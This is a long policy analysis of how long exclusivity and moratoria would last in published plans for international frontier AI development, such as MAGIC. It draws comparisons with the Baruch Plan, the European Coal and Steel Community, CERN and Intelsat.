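# How long exclusivity lasts in published plans for international frontier AI development

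## What exclusivity is and the ways it can end

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have published plans for governments to jointly control frontier AI, the most capable AI systems of the day. Some plans would reserve the most advanced work for a single international project, while others would ban that work for everyone until conditions change. All are still proposals. The plans focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people at all cognitive tasks.

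Exclusivity is a rule that only one named project, or only the members of one agreement, may develop AI above a set limit. A moratorium is a ban on development above a set limit, with or without an exempt project, so exclusivity is a moratorium with a named exception. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed making one consortium the world's only developer of advanced AI, with a global moratorium for everyone else.

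Such a rule raises the question of when everyone else may build again. Finke (2026) observed in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that early work on these agreements naturally concentrated on the restrictions and gave little attention to how they would weaken or end.

### The case for a single developer

Companies or countries competing to build AGI have a reason to hurry that a sole developer does not, because a developer that stops to run safety tests loses ground to rivals that don't. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research group Forethought, asks for "at least a short-term monopoly" and gives two further reasons. First, if AI systems begin to do AI research themselves, progress could speed up sharply, and the power to pause for even a few months during that period could be very valuable. Second, the author expects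 a monopolist to have an easier time guarding a trained model's weights, the large set of numbers that anyone could copy to obtain the model.

Each of these reasons has a reply, and several of the replies come from the same group. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concerns a merger of Western efforts rather than a worldwide project, but much of the reasoning carries over. Teams inside one project can still race each other. Regulation might slow several competing projects without a merger. China might respond to a merged project by speeding up, and a single store of model weights would attract more determined thieves. The most serious objection is about power. With no competitors, fewer people have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world gets worse access to the technology. The project's founders could write in checks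 and balances, but such policies are easier to reverse than competition. The note's best guess, held with little confidence, is that centralizing would do more harm than good.

The length of exclusivity matters to both sides of this dispute. A monopoly's benefits come mostly during one dangerous period, but it concentrates power for as long as it lasts, and perhaps longer. Someone who accepts both points could support exclusivity for five years and oppose it for fifty.

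### How a compute threshold makes it a rule

A rule that nobody else may build advanced AI is hard to enforce as it stands, because inspectors cannot measure the abilities of a system that does not exist yet. Most plans therefore regulate something inspectors can count, such as the computation used in training. This is measured in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation by a computer. Total training computation is a rough guide to ability, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes it as a key determinant of what a model can do. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a rule applies.

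The treaty limits how much computing power a training run may use. Each member government orders the data centres and cloud companies on its territory to refuse any larger run, and the members check on one another. Only the international project is exempt. Hausenloy and colleagues favour this measure because chips are physical and easy to detect, cloud companies already track the size of training runs, and every design of AI needs computing power.

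The threshold has to change, however, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, and a fixed threshold would allow increasingly capable systems. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower it over time, and Forethought would let the international body change it. Whoever can change the threshold can also end exclusivity, without amending the clause that sets how long the treaty lasts. Finke points out that raising the threshold far enough is equivalent to terminating the agreement, and he expects any relaxation to come as a series of gradual increases.

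### Three durations that are easy to confuse

A plan's duration can mean how long the treaty is in force, how long outsiders are barred, or how long the project exists. Authors often give one of these figures, and readers mistake it for another.

Suppose ten states sign a treaty in 2030 that has no end date. The treaty creates a laboratory with a ten-year charter and forbids anyone else to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP until 2045. In 2040 the charter expires and the members close the laboratory. In 2045 the ban ends and any company may train models above that limit, though the treaty still requires members to report accidents and admit inspectors. The laboratory lasted ten years and the ban fifteen, while the treaty continues indefinitely.

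For the five years after 2040, outsiders still cannot build, but neither can anybody else, so the exclusivity has become a moratorium. If the bar had instead lifted in 2035, the laboratory would have continued for five years as one developer among many. A company waiting outside can start building only when the bar ends, whether or not the laboratory is still running.

### Six ways exclusivity can end

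The simplest way to end exclusivity is on a fixed date. States are used to fixed terms. Koremenos (2016), in *The Continent of International Law*, drew a random sample of treaties on economics, the environment, human rights and security, and found that the typical one has a finite duration. Over 80 percent of the economic agreements do. A date is also easy to verify, but the danger may be no smaller when it arrives. Finke adds that developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing to surge ahead, and that lobbyists who know the renewal date can time their pressure to it.

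An exit condition ends exclusivity when a given state of affairs is reached, such as proven safety. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) would hold superintelligence back until developers can build it safely. This condition addresses the right concern, but somebody has to judge whether it has been met, and people with money at stake will work to satisfy its wording regardless of its purpose. Finke describes a trial that shows how unreliable such a test can be. Testers spent a total of 3,000 hours attacking one AI system's safeguards, and none of them got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. Finke also surveyed arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty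 of 1922 to the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty, so there is little precedent to draw on.

Members can also vote to end exclusivity. Even if a treaty has no clause about this, Article 54 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets general rules for agreements between states, lets the parties end the treaty at any time if all of them consent. Requiring unanimity gives every member a veto over ending the ban. The people with the most to gain from ending it are outside the treaty and have no vote.

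Cooperation can continue when a new treaty replaces an old one. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas for a limited term. Governments renegotiated the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983 as growers' fortunes changed. She argues that short terms suit uncertain conditions because states will commit themselves more deeply when they know they can adjust the bargain later. The argument fits AI, where conditions are highly uncertain, and Forethought would begin with an interim treaty and set a deadline for definitive arrangements. But the interim treaty's successor could renew exclusivity, narrow it or drop it, so expiry alone would not free outsiders from exclusivity.

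A member may leave. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 between the United States and the Soviet Union was unlimited in duration, but the United States withdrew in 2002. If a small state leaves an AI agreement, exclusivity continues among the remaining members, but if the United States or China leaves, little of it remains. Finke would permit withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, roughly the time the fastest builders have needed to complete a frontier data centre. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention rules out withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 makes a narrow exception for a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely case would be a state outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members.

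Exclusivity can also end without anyone deciding to end it, because members can no longer enforce the limit. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes how this could happen in *The Closing Window*. Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a threshold starts out a thousand times lower than a dangerous system requires, that margin lasts a little over six years at the slow rate and about twenty months at the fast rate. Developers might also learn to spread one large training run over many small, unmonitored clusters, or smugglers might scatter chips too widely for anyone to trace. Barnett rates losing track of hardware as difficult to reverse and algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. A leak of a trained model would end exclusivity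 even faster, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few.

Barnett concludes that governments would probably need some limits on AI research itself to hold progress back for more than a few months. Without such limits, a plan's twenty-year bar might hold for only a short time.

### What happens if nobody decides

The effect of a date or a scheduled vote depends on the default, which is the result if the date passes without action or the vote fails. Suppose the treaty among the ten states in the earlier example calls for a vote in 2045, with seven votes needed to carry it, and the states split five to five. If the bar lapses unless members renew it, outsiders may build immediately, but if it continues unless members lift it, outsiders must wait, perhaps for good.

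Finke recommends that an agreement end after five years, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties cannot agree on those conditions, they may agree either to extend the agreement for two years or to terminate it. He does not say what happens if they can agree on neither. His statement that the agreement "should end after 5 years" suggests that it would lapse, but that is an inference.

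According to Koremenos, a treaty with no duration clause lasts indefinitely by default under international law, with a presumption against any right to withdraw. If a treaty created a monopoly without providing for its end, that default would favour keeping the monopoly. But most AI plans are essays or policy papers, which may leave duration for negotiators to settle, so a missing clause in one of them is weak evidence that anyone wanted exclusivity to be permanent.

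### Four questions and four labels

Four questions bring out what a plan would mean for those outside it.

1. What is exclusive? The answer might be all training above a threshold, only AGI or superintelligence, or only access to a shared laboratory.
2. What ends it? One of the six endings above, or several together.
3. Who decides? It could be every member, a majority, a council of experts or one powerful state.
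4. What is the default if they do not decide?

The answers place each plan under one of four labels:

- Open-ended: the authors state that exclusivity lasts without a date, whether or not they name exit conditions.
- Phased: the authors divide it into stages, with a date or condition that moves the plan from one to the next.
- Unstated: the authors do not give its length or how it ends. The label applies even where a reader could make a fair guess.
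- No exclusivity: nobody receives a sole right to build. Outsiders may be free to compete, or a moratorium may bind everyone alike. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, for example, the world delays superintelligence until 2040 while dozens of companies catch up with the frontier.

Some plans are open-ended in one respect and phased in another. The main label then describes the bar on outsiders, and a few added words describe the rest. If the bar loosens in stages under a treaty with no end date, the plan is "phased, under an open-ended treaty". If the project moves through stages but the bar has no end date, the plan is "open-ended, with a phased project". If the bar moves through dated stages but the last stage has no end date, the plan is "phased, with an open-ended last stage". The invented treaty of 2030 has a single stage with a fixed end date, so it counts as "phased, under an open-ended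 treaty".

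## Four earlier international bodies and how long they were meant to last

Plans for international AI development borrow from four older models. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous atomic work under a single world authority. The European Coal and Steel Community put two industries in six countries under common rules from 1952 to 2002. CERN, the particle physics laboratory in Geneva, is the model for several proposed AI laboratories. Intelsat, which built the first worldwide communications satellite system, is the model for a proposed AGI project. The founders of each treated duration differently, and Intelsat's history departed far from its founding timetable.

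### The Baruch Plan

The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In March, an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal finished a detailed plan for international control, which became the US State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946). According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, this plan relied more on openness and cooperation between the United States and the Soviet Union than on immediate punishment. Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the UN commission, made important changes to it. He presented his version on 14 June 1946 in a speech that Atomic Archive reproduces as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), which proposed an International Atomic Development Authority.

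The Authority's monopoly would have covered only dangerous work. It would have had the "sole and exclusive right" to research atomic explosives. It would also have managed every plant that made fissionable material in dangerous quantities, and owned what those plants produced. Countries and their citizens could still have run research reactors, made radioactive tracers and, to some extent, generated power, all under licence. Baruch admitted that the line between dangerous and harmless work was "not hard and fast" and wanted it constantly re-examined. The monopoly could therefore have grown or shrunk as the science changed, as an AI monopoly would if its compute threshold moved.

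Baruch wanted control to be introduced in stages. The Authority's charter would either fix the stages or set out how to move from one to the next. At first the United States would disclose only what other governments needed to understand its proposals. It would share more once the treaty was in force and the Authority existed, and it would hand over control of its own atomic activities as each stage required. It would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when an adequate system of control was working and punishments were in place. Baruch gave no dates and did not say who would judge when control was adequate.

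All of these stages establish the monopoly, and Baruch gave no date or condition for countries to take dangerous work back. He did not call the arrangement permanent either, so its length is unstated. He argued that a monopoly makes inspection easier because, if only the Authority may lawfully run a dangerous plant, any such plant in other hands is a clear warning, whatever its owner claims to be doing. That argument does not weaken with time, which suggests a permanent monopoly, though this is an inference. However, Baruch offered his speech as a basis for discussion, and a duration clause would have belonged in the charter, which never came into existence.

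The talks failed by the end of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The two powers expected very different things from an agreement, had conflicting interests around the world, and had grown more distrustful of each other since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch gave his speech, the American administration had given up whatever hope it had of an agreement. The documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the negotiations closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

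The quarrel over Baruch's plan was partly about duration. The United States was the only country with the bomb, and under the plan it would have remained so until the controls worked. Within days the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counter-proposal that dealt with the weapons first. Smith (1946), writing from the American embassy in Moscow, reported that it would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and provide for the destruction of existing stocks. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to accept inspection while the United States kept its atomic weapons for an undefined period. Baruch also wanted to stop the great powers from using their United Nations veto to protect violators, so the Soviet Union could not have blocked its own punishment for a violation.

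Baruch thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949, and the UN commission closed in 1952 without having put any controls in place.

Zaidi and Dafoe list several reasons why AI is a poor match for this history, and two of them affect how long a monopoly could last. Exclusivity would be harder to maintain because private companies do most AI development, the knowledge is widespread and the barriers to entry are lower than for nuclear weapons. The temptation to break out might also last longer. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the strategic value of more capable AI levels off.

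### The European Coal and Steel Community

Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands signed the *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* in Paris on 18 April 1951. They gave a nine-member High Authority, independent of their governments, the power to make binding decisions about the two industries. They abolished tariffs, quotas and subsidies on coal and steel traded among themselves.

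The Community pooled control of coal and steel without creating a monopoly or granting exclusivity. Article 83 left the ownership of coal and steel companies as it was, and Article 5 confined the Community to "limited direct intervention", with action on production only when circumstances made it absolutely necessary. The High Authority also had to maintain normal conditions of competition. A plan that borrows from the Community therefore adopts a shared regulator, which could oversee many developers or only one.

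Article 97 of the ECSC Treaty set its term at fifty years from entry into force. Writing as that term was about to run out, Pescatore (2002), a former judge at the European Court of Justice, recalled in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification* that people had originally regarded it "almost as an eternity".

The founders expected the rules to change over the half-century, and they provided two ways to change them. Under Article 96, any member government or the High Authority could propose an amendment after the transition period. The Council, where the governments sat, could then call a conference by a two-thirds majority, and any amendment agreed there took effect only after every member had ratified it.

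Article 95 provided a quicker way to adjust the High Authority's powers after unforeseen difficulties or a profound economic or technical change. The High Authority and five-sixths of the Council jointly proposed the adjustment, the Court checked it, and the Assembly approved it by three-quarters of the votes cast. The adjustment did not need national ratification, but it could not alter the Community's basic aims.

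The treaty's general provisions include a procedure for joining but none for leaving or for renewing the treaty. Extending it beyond fifty years would have required an amendment to Article 97, and every member had to ratify amendments. Any one government could therefore have ended the treaty by refusing to extend it. Under an open-ended treaty, a government with a veto over termination can instead keep the treaty in force.

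The ECSC treaty entered into force on 23 July 1952 and expired on 23 July 2002, after about a decade of preparation. According to CVCE's *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty*, the members decided in the early 1990s to move the ECSC's coal and steel work gradually under the treaty of the broader European Community. In June 1997 their leaders asked for proposals to spend the income from the ECSC's reserves on research linked to the two industries. Under the *Protocol on the financial consequences of the expiry of the ECSC Treaty*, which governments had agreed alongside the Treaty of Nice in 2001, all the ECSC's assets and liabilities passed to the European Community the day after the treaty expired.

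After the treaty ended, the European Commission still had old loans to wind up. The European Court of Auditors' *Winding-up of the European Coal and Steel Community nearly completed as planned* reports that by then the remaining assets earned too little to sustain the research programme because interest rates were low.

The handover was smooth largely because a permanent treaty was already in place to take over. Pescatore, who took part in the negotiations for the European Economic Community in the 1950s, explains that its drafters had the fifty-year limit in mind when they wrote their own duration clause, and chose an unlimited period instead. A steelmaker would have noticed little difference on 24 July 2002, since the rules of the wider common market applied. If a fixed-term AI treaty expired with no such successor, the change would be far more abrupt.

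### CERN

CERN also began with a temporary arrangement. On 15 February 1952, European governments signed an agreement that created a council to plan an international laboratory. They extended that agreement on 30 June 1953, the day before they opened CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) for signature. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* accordingly divides the early history into a planning stage and an interim stage. The convention took effect on 29 September 1954.

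CERN's member states gave it no monopoly. Under Article II of its convention, it does purely scientific research, does no military work, and publishes its results or otherwise makes them generally available. The article also requires CERN's laboratories to cooperate with those of the member states and to avoid duplicating their research as far as possible, which implies that national laboratories will keep working in the same field. A country that disliked CERN's choices would be legally free to build its own accelerator, though the cost of doing so has given CERN a strong position.

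The convention has no fixed term. Instead, the members agreed on several ways in which a state, a programme or the whole organisation could stop:

- Under Article XII a member may give notice once the convention has been in force for seven years, and it leaves at the end of the following financial year. The seven years ended in 1961, so a member can now go with between one and two years' notice, unless it has committed itself to a minimum period in a particular programme.
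- Article XIII covers a member that fails to meet its obligations. It loses membership if the council so decides.
- Article XIV dissolves CERN if fewer than five members remain. The members may also dissolve it at any time by agreement.

CERN can close a single programme without any of this and continue as an institution. Under the version of the convention in force since 1971, the council may remove the original accelerator programme from CERN's basic work by a two-thirds majority, provided that no participating member votes against. The participating members then share any surplus or deficit in proportion to what they have paid.

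CERN continues by default, which is easy to accept because it does not prevent anyone else from doing similar work. The same terms would have a very different effect under a monopoly, because a state that withdrew from the project would still need permission to build frontier AI. An AI plan that adopts CERN's structure and adds exclusivity therefore needs a rule for states that withdraw, which CERN's convention does not contain.

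### Intelsat's temporary agreement

Intelsat was closer to the arrangements some AI plans propose than CERN or the Coal and Steel Community were. It ran a commercially valuable technology for many states, and its founders wanted its system to be the only one of its kind. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) traces its origins to the competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was ahead in space, but the United States led in communications satellites. A worldwide system would give the Americans a quick success and win them influence in developing countries. It would also prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a monopoly that served only rich countries. Rein and Frank, in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System*, date the policy to an offer by President Kennedy in 1961. In 1962 Congress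 passed an act that led to the creation of Comsat, a private company that was to work with other countries on the system.

The Americans wanted to move fast and keep control. Their partners accepted terms that favoured the United States, but only temporarily and in return for an American promise to renegotiate. The agreement, which Her Majesty's Stationery Office published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), opened for signature and took effect on 20 August 1964.

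Each member's vote depended on its expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 60 percent at the start. A cap on new members' shares kept the US share above half, however many countries joined. Important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points of support beyond the largest member's vote. For some decisions on budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after sixty days without agreement. Comsat managed the satellites.

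Article IX set the timetable for replacing these terms:

1. The governing committee would report on permanent arrangements within a year of the first global system becoming operational, and in any case by 1 January 1969.
2. The United States would call an international conference within three months of the report.
3. The members would "seek to ensure" a permanent agreement as early as practicable, aiming for it to enter into force by 1 January 1970.

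The members had hoped for basic global coverage in late 1967, but the satellites did not reach every continent until 1969. If the deadline had depended only on coverage, the committee could have waited until 1970 to report. Because the first step also set a fixed date, the committee reported in December 1968.

Article IX also limited what the negotiators could change. The permanent arrangements had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the body that coordinates radio frequencies. They also had to protect members' existing investments, give every party a chance to influence general policy, and follow the principles in the preamble, which included a single global system. In 1964, then, the members agreed to renegotiate who controlled Intelsat, but they meant to keep a single system.

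Article XV is the most important clause for anyone copying this model. It kept the temporary agreement in force until the permanent one replaced it, so a missed deadline would have left the original terms in place.

### Three years late

The negotiators did not come close to meeting the deadline. The first conference opened on 24 February 1969 and spent its early days on an agenda and rules of procedure. The list of papers for the *Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements for the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium* (1969) includes three successive versions of the agenda. A preparatory committee then met three times to reduce the number of competing proposals. The target date had already passed when a second conference met in February 1970.

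Japan and Australia proposed a compromise at that conference, and a working group spent the rest of the year turning it into a draft. A final conference began on 14 April 1971 and agreed the text in May. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) opened for signature on 20 August 1971, exactly seven years after the temporary agreement, and entered into force on 12 February 1973. The temporary arrangement, which was meant to last a little over five years, had lasted almost eight and a half.

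The temporary terms nearly lasted longer. Under Article XX, the new agreement could enter into force only within eighteen months of opening for signature, by 20 February 1973. It did so eight days before that deadline. If it had not, Article XV of the 1964 agreement would have kept the temporary terms in effect until governments negotiated something else.

Delay suited the United States better than its partners, because the United States kept its majority and Comsat kept the management contract while the talks went on. The United States could also veto the outcome, since the new agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the members, and those members had to hold at least two-thirds of the voting shares, which was impossible without the American share.

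The Americans still gave up much of their position. Under the permanent agreement, no member could cast more than 40 percent of the votes on the board, however much it used the system. Comsat's management contract would end six years after the agreement entered into force, with a study of permanent management due within one year, recommendations within four, and a decision by the members within five. Forethought notes that the Americans already expected to lose ground when they made their promise in 1964. The case shows that a dominant state can honour a commitment to renegotiate even when the default favours it. However, the stakes were lower than they would be with AGI, and winning the other members' goodwill was one of the United States' aims.

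### What members could do with rival satellites

The preamble to Intelsat's 1964 agreement expresses a desire for a "single global commercial communications satellite system", but none of the fifteen articles expressly forbids members from building another. Forethought nevertheless says that separate regional systems were not allowed in this period. Any such ban must have rested on the preamble's principles and on how members understood them.

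The members had to settle the question when they negotiated the permanent agreement. The United States wanted to keep excluding regional systems. As a compromise, the members kept a single global system as their stated aim but added a procedure, in Article XIV, for setting up other systems.

Under Article XIV of the Intelsat agreement, a member state that wanted its own satellite had to consult Intelsat first. For domestic telephone calls, it consulted Intelsat's board, which considered only whether the satellite was technically compatible with Intelsat's use of radio frequencies and orbits. For international calls, it consulted the assembly of all member states, which also considered whether the satellite would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm" or endanger direct links among the members. For specialised services, such as weather observation, the assembly checked only technical compatibility.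 Article XIV did not apply to facilities built purely for national security.

In every case Italy would have received a recommendation within six months. The article does not ban going ahead after an unfavourable recommendation, so a government was free to do so. But members had a general duty to act consistently with the agreement's principles, including the aim of a single system, so ignoring a recommendation would have invited a legal argument. This rule was much weaker than the compute thresholds in AI plans, under which an unauthorised training run would be a plain violation.

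The limits also applied only to members. The Soviet Union launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small, and Intelsat kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. According to Forethought, European governments had considered threatening to create a rival system in the early 1960s, then realised they lacked the technology. For many years, therefore, Intelsat's exclusivity depended mainly on satellites being hard to build. When more countries and companies became able to build them, consultation did little to protect that exclusivity.

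### How competition ended it

Intelsat's members set up domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones, such as Eutelsat and Arabsat, in the 1980s. The largest change came in the 1980s, when the United States, which had argued hardest for a single system, decided to authorise private international satellites separate from Intelsat, on certain conditions. Lawyers disputed whether the 1971 agreement permitted this.

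The main condition was that the new companies could sell or lease satellite capacity only for communications that did not connect to the public telephone network, except in emergencies. It appears in a US regulatory text reproduced by JAXA, Japan's space agency, and was meant to protect Intelsat from significant economic harm, the same test as in Article XIV. American officials accepted that no such rule could be "air-tight", but they thought it would hold, partly because foreign telephone authorities policed the services in their own countries. By then, Intelsat's exclusivity had shrunk to its most valuable market, ordinary international telephone traffic.

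In the 1990s Intelsat lost calls between fixed points to fibre-optic cables. Article XIV covered satellites and their supporting facilities, so a company laying a cable across the Atlantic had no duty to consult Intelsat. The founders had defined the restricted activity by its technology, and customers moved to a different one, much as AI developers could find ways around a compute threshold.

Competition also undermined Intelsat's pricing. Under Article V, it charged every customer the same rate for the same type of use. When rivals forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it also had to cut them in developing countries, where it could otherwise have charged much more. Developed countries gradually lost interest in supporting Intelsat. Meanwhile, the end of the Cold War had removed much of the American motive for using a satellite system to win support abroad. Intelsat became a private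 company in 2001. This explanation comes from a Forethought study that focuses on the early years and covers privatisation briefly, so other causes may have mattered too.

The main text of the 1971 agreement set no fixed term and no procedure for selling the business, though any member could withdraw on three months' notice. Article XVII let governments amend the agreement without unanimity. An amendment needed a two-thirds vote in the assembly, then acceptance either by two-thirds of the member states holding two-thirds of the investment shares, or by 85 percent of the member states. Once in force, it bound the states that had not accepted it.

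The table compares the founders' intentions with what happened.

| Step | Intention in 1964 | Outcome | What brought it about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on permanent terms | By 1 January 1969 | December 1968 | The original timetable |
| Permanent agreement in force | By 1 January 1970 | 12 February 1973 | The original timetable, delayed by bargaining |
| Smaller American vote | All parties to have a say in policy | Cap of 40 percent from 1973 | Bargaining, which the United States had expected |
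| End of Comsat's management | Left open for the 1969 report | Six-year transition from 1973 | Bargaining, then a dated plan |
| Procedure for rival satellites | None; a single system was the aim | Consultation rules from 1973 | Bargaining, against American wishes |
| Private international satellites | None | US authorisation in the 1980s | A change in American policy |
| Privatisation | None | 2001 | Competition and the end of the Cold War |

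Intelsat's founders planned a change in who controlled it, which came late, but they did not plan an end to its exclusivity. That exclusivity loosened first because members bargained for an exception, and later because rivals became able to compete. The permanent agreement is therefore a poor precedent for scheduling the end of a monopoly, though the temporary one is a good precedent for scheduling a renegotiation.

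The treaty remained in force after both the exclusivity and the public ownership ended. Governments amended it and kept a small intergovernmental organisation, ITSO, to oversee the private company. The amended text, which appears in the Irish Department of Foreign Affairs' *Treaty Series 2009* (2009), includes "lifeline" obligations meant to protect countries that depend on the company's satellites.

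In 2026, ITSO was still protecting the radio frequencies and orbital positions that its member states had held in common since before privatisation. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026) describes a new amendment that protects these rights if the company gives them up, misuses them or goes bankrupt. The amendment took effect too late for the position at 177 degrees east, which the responsible national authority had asked to cancel four days earlier.

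## 2023: the Multinational AGI Consortium, a monopoly with no stated end

In October 2023, a few weeks before the UK's AI Safety Summit, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed giving one AI developer, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), a legal monopoly. Intelsat's founders, by contrast, expressed their hope for a single satellite system in a preamble.

Andrea Miotti, who then led governance work at the AI company Conjecture, helped write the proposal and three companion texts: a magazine article, a policy paper and a draft treaty. The proposal gives no date or condition for letting others build. The companion texts come closer to giving one, but they do not fully agree with each other.

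### One developer and a ban for everyone else

Only MAGIC could train models above a compute threshold. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP in a footnote, given how much compute frontier models used at the time. Another footnote outlines a version with two thresholds. Developers would face audits and reporting duties in their own country above the lower "Frontier Threshold", and training would be illegal by default above the higher "Horizon Threshold".

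A government that joined MAGIC would still have to accept the ban for its own companies and laboratories, and in return it would share in MAGIC's results. The proposal calls for "broad participation in the moratorium, but narrow participation in the most advanced research". MAGIC would select scientists for their expertise, with security checks and some regard for international balance, and it would vet its findings before sharing them even with researchers from member countries. Almost everyone in the member states would therefore be excluded from the most advanced research for as long as MAGIC's exclusivity lasted.

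The proposal predicts that the first benefits would be scientific discoveries, which cost little to copy and could go to every member. Profits would come later, once member states began using general-purpose systems. The proposal calls for dividing those profits fairly but gives no formula. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment.

Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single facility, but they acknowledge that centralizing research could slow innovation. They would also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. This would allow more varied research while still excluding outsiders.

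### What MAGIC could build, and in what order

MAGIC's task would be to build advanced AI as safely as possible, however long that took. Hausenloy and colleagues object to the way companies make today's largest models, because nobody understands the computations inside them and some of their abilities come to light only after millions of people have used them. MAGIC would look for designs with known limits, in this order:

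1. It experiments with models at the level of the best existing ones, which in 2023 meant OpenAI's GPT-4.
2. It works on safer designs until they match existing capabilities and are provably safe.
3. If that succeeds, it slowly makes its systems more capable.
4. If it cannot prove its systems safe, it stops building and waits for new evidence or a breakthrough.

The proposal also sets an order for the subjects of research. MAGIC could begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, such as curing cancer. The example given is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. After automating research in narrow fields, MAGIC could move on to general-purpose AI if its systems were safe enough, though the proposal does not specify who would judge that. This order is hard to reconcile with the other one, in which MAGIC would start by experimenting with models like GPT-4, already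 a general-purpose system. Perhaps MAGIC would study general systems in private and release only narrow ones, but that is a guess.

These stages all govern MAGIC. A company in a member country may not train above the threshold, because the ban depends on the amount of computation and not on anything MAGIC has achieved. If MAGIC proves a system safe in 2035 and starts on a more capable one, the company might get to use MAGIC's finished systems, but it still may not train a rival above the threshold. If MAGIC instead fails in 2035 and stops building, the ban still applies.

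MAGIC's scientists would sign non-compete clauses to keep them out of similar projects after they left. Such projects would already be illegal in every member state during the moratorium, so the clause would matter most in countries outside the treaty or after the ban ended. It may therefore have been included with the end of the ban in mind, but the proposal doesn't give its length, and it may be no more than a standard security precaution.

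### Why the ban would widen

Hausenloy and colleagues would respond to algorithmic progress by lowering the threshold. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026), a report that builds on MAGIC, estimates that each year better training methods triple what developers get from the same amount of computation. Improvements made after training roughly triple it again, for a total of about tenfold a year. At that rate, MAGIC would have to divide the threshold by about ten every year to hold outsiders at the same level of ability.

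| Years after the start | Threshold in FLOP, with threefold yearly gains | Threshold in FLOP, with tenfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^24 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 10^22 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 10^20 |
| 6 | 1.4 × 10^21 | 10^18 |

A university training run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP would be one-fiftieth of the limit when the treaty starts. The same run would become illegal during the fourth year if gains are threefold a year, and during the second if they are tenfold.

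The ban still holds outsiders to the level of ability reached in 2023, but it now affects many more people. Lennart Heim, a researcher whom Hausenloy and colleagues cite, estimated that fewer than 100 organisations, and probably about 30, could gather enough chips to train a frontier model. Far more can afford a training run a thousand times smaller. The falling limit would also eventually cover some of the narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging, that the proposal promises to leave alone. Meanwhile, MAGIC could keep advancing, so its lead over everyone else would grow.

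MAGIC's own discoveries could make the threshold fall faster. It might, for example, try to match existing abilities with smaller opaque models. According to the proposal, outsiders could apply such techniques to the largest models and make them much more capable. If one of those techniques leaked, MAGIC would have a reason to lower the threshold again, which would tighten the ban on everyone else.

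One clause may allow the threshold to rise as well as fall. The paper proposes combining a falling threshold with safety research "such that the highest available capabilities threshold is being used". This may mean that MAGIC should keep the threshold as high as safety allows, in which case better safety research could one day raise it. The wording is too unclear to be sure, and the paper never explicitly discusses raising the threshold.

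### What the authors seem to have intended

The proposal uses "long-term" several times, with different implications. Hausenloy and colleagues hope that MAGIC will "lay the groundwork for long-term, safe regulation", which makes it sound like a step towards something else. They also explain how to make the moratorium "sustainable in the long-term", mainly by tracking and restricting chips, which implies a ban that lasts for years. Elsewhere they concede that computation may in the long term become a poor guide to a model's power, so they knew their main tool might become less effective. They evidently expected the ban to last long enough to need maintenance, but that could mean ten years or a hundred.

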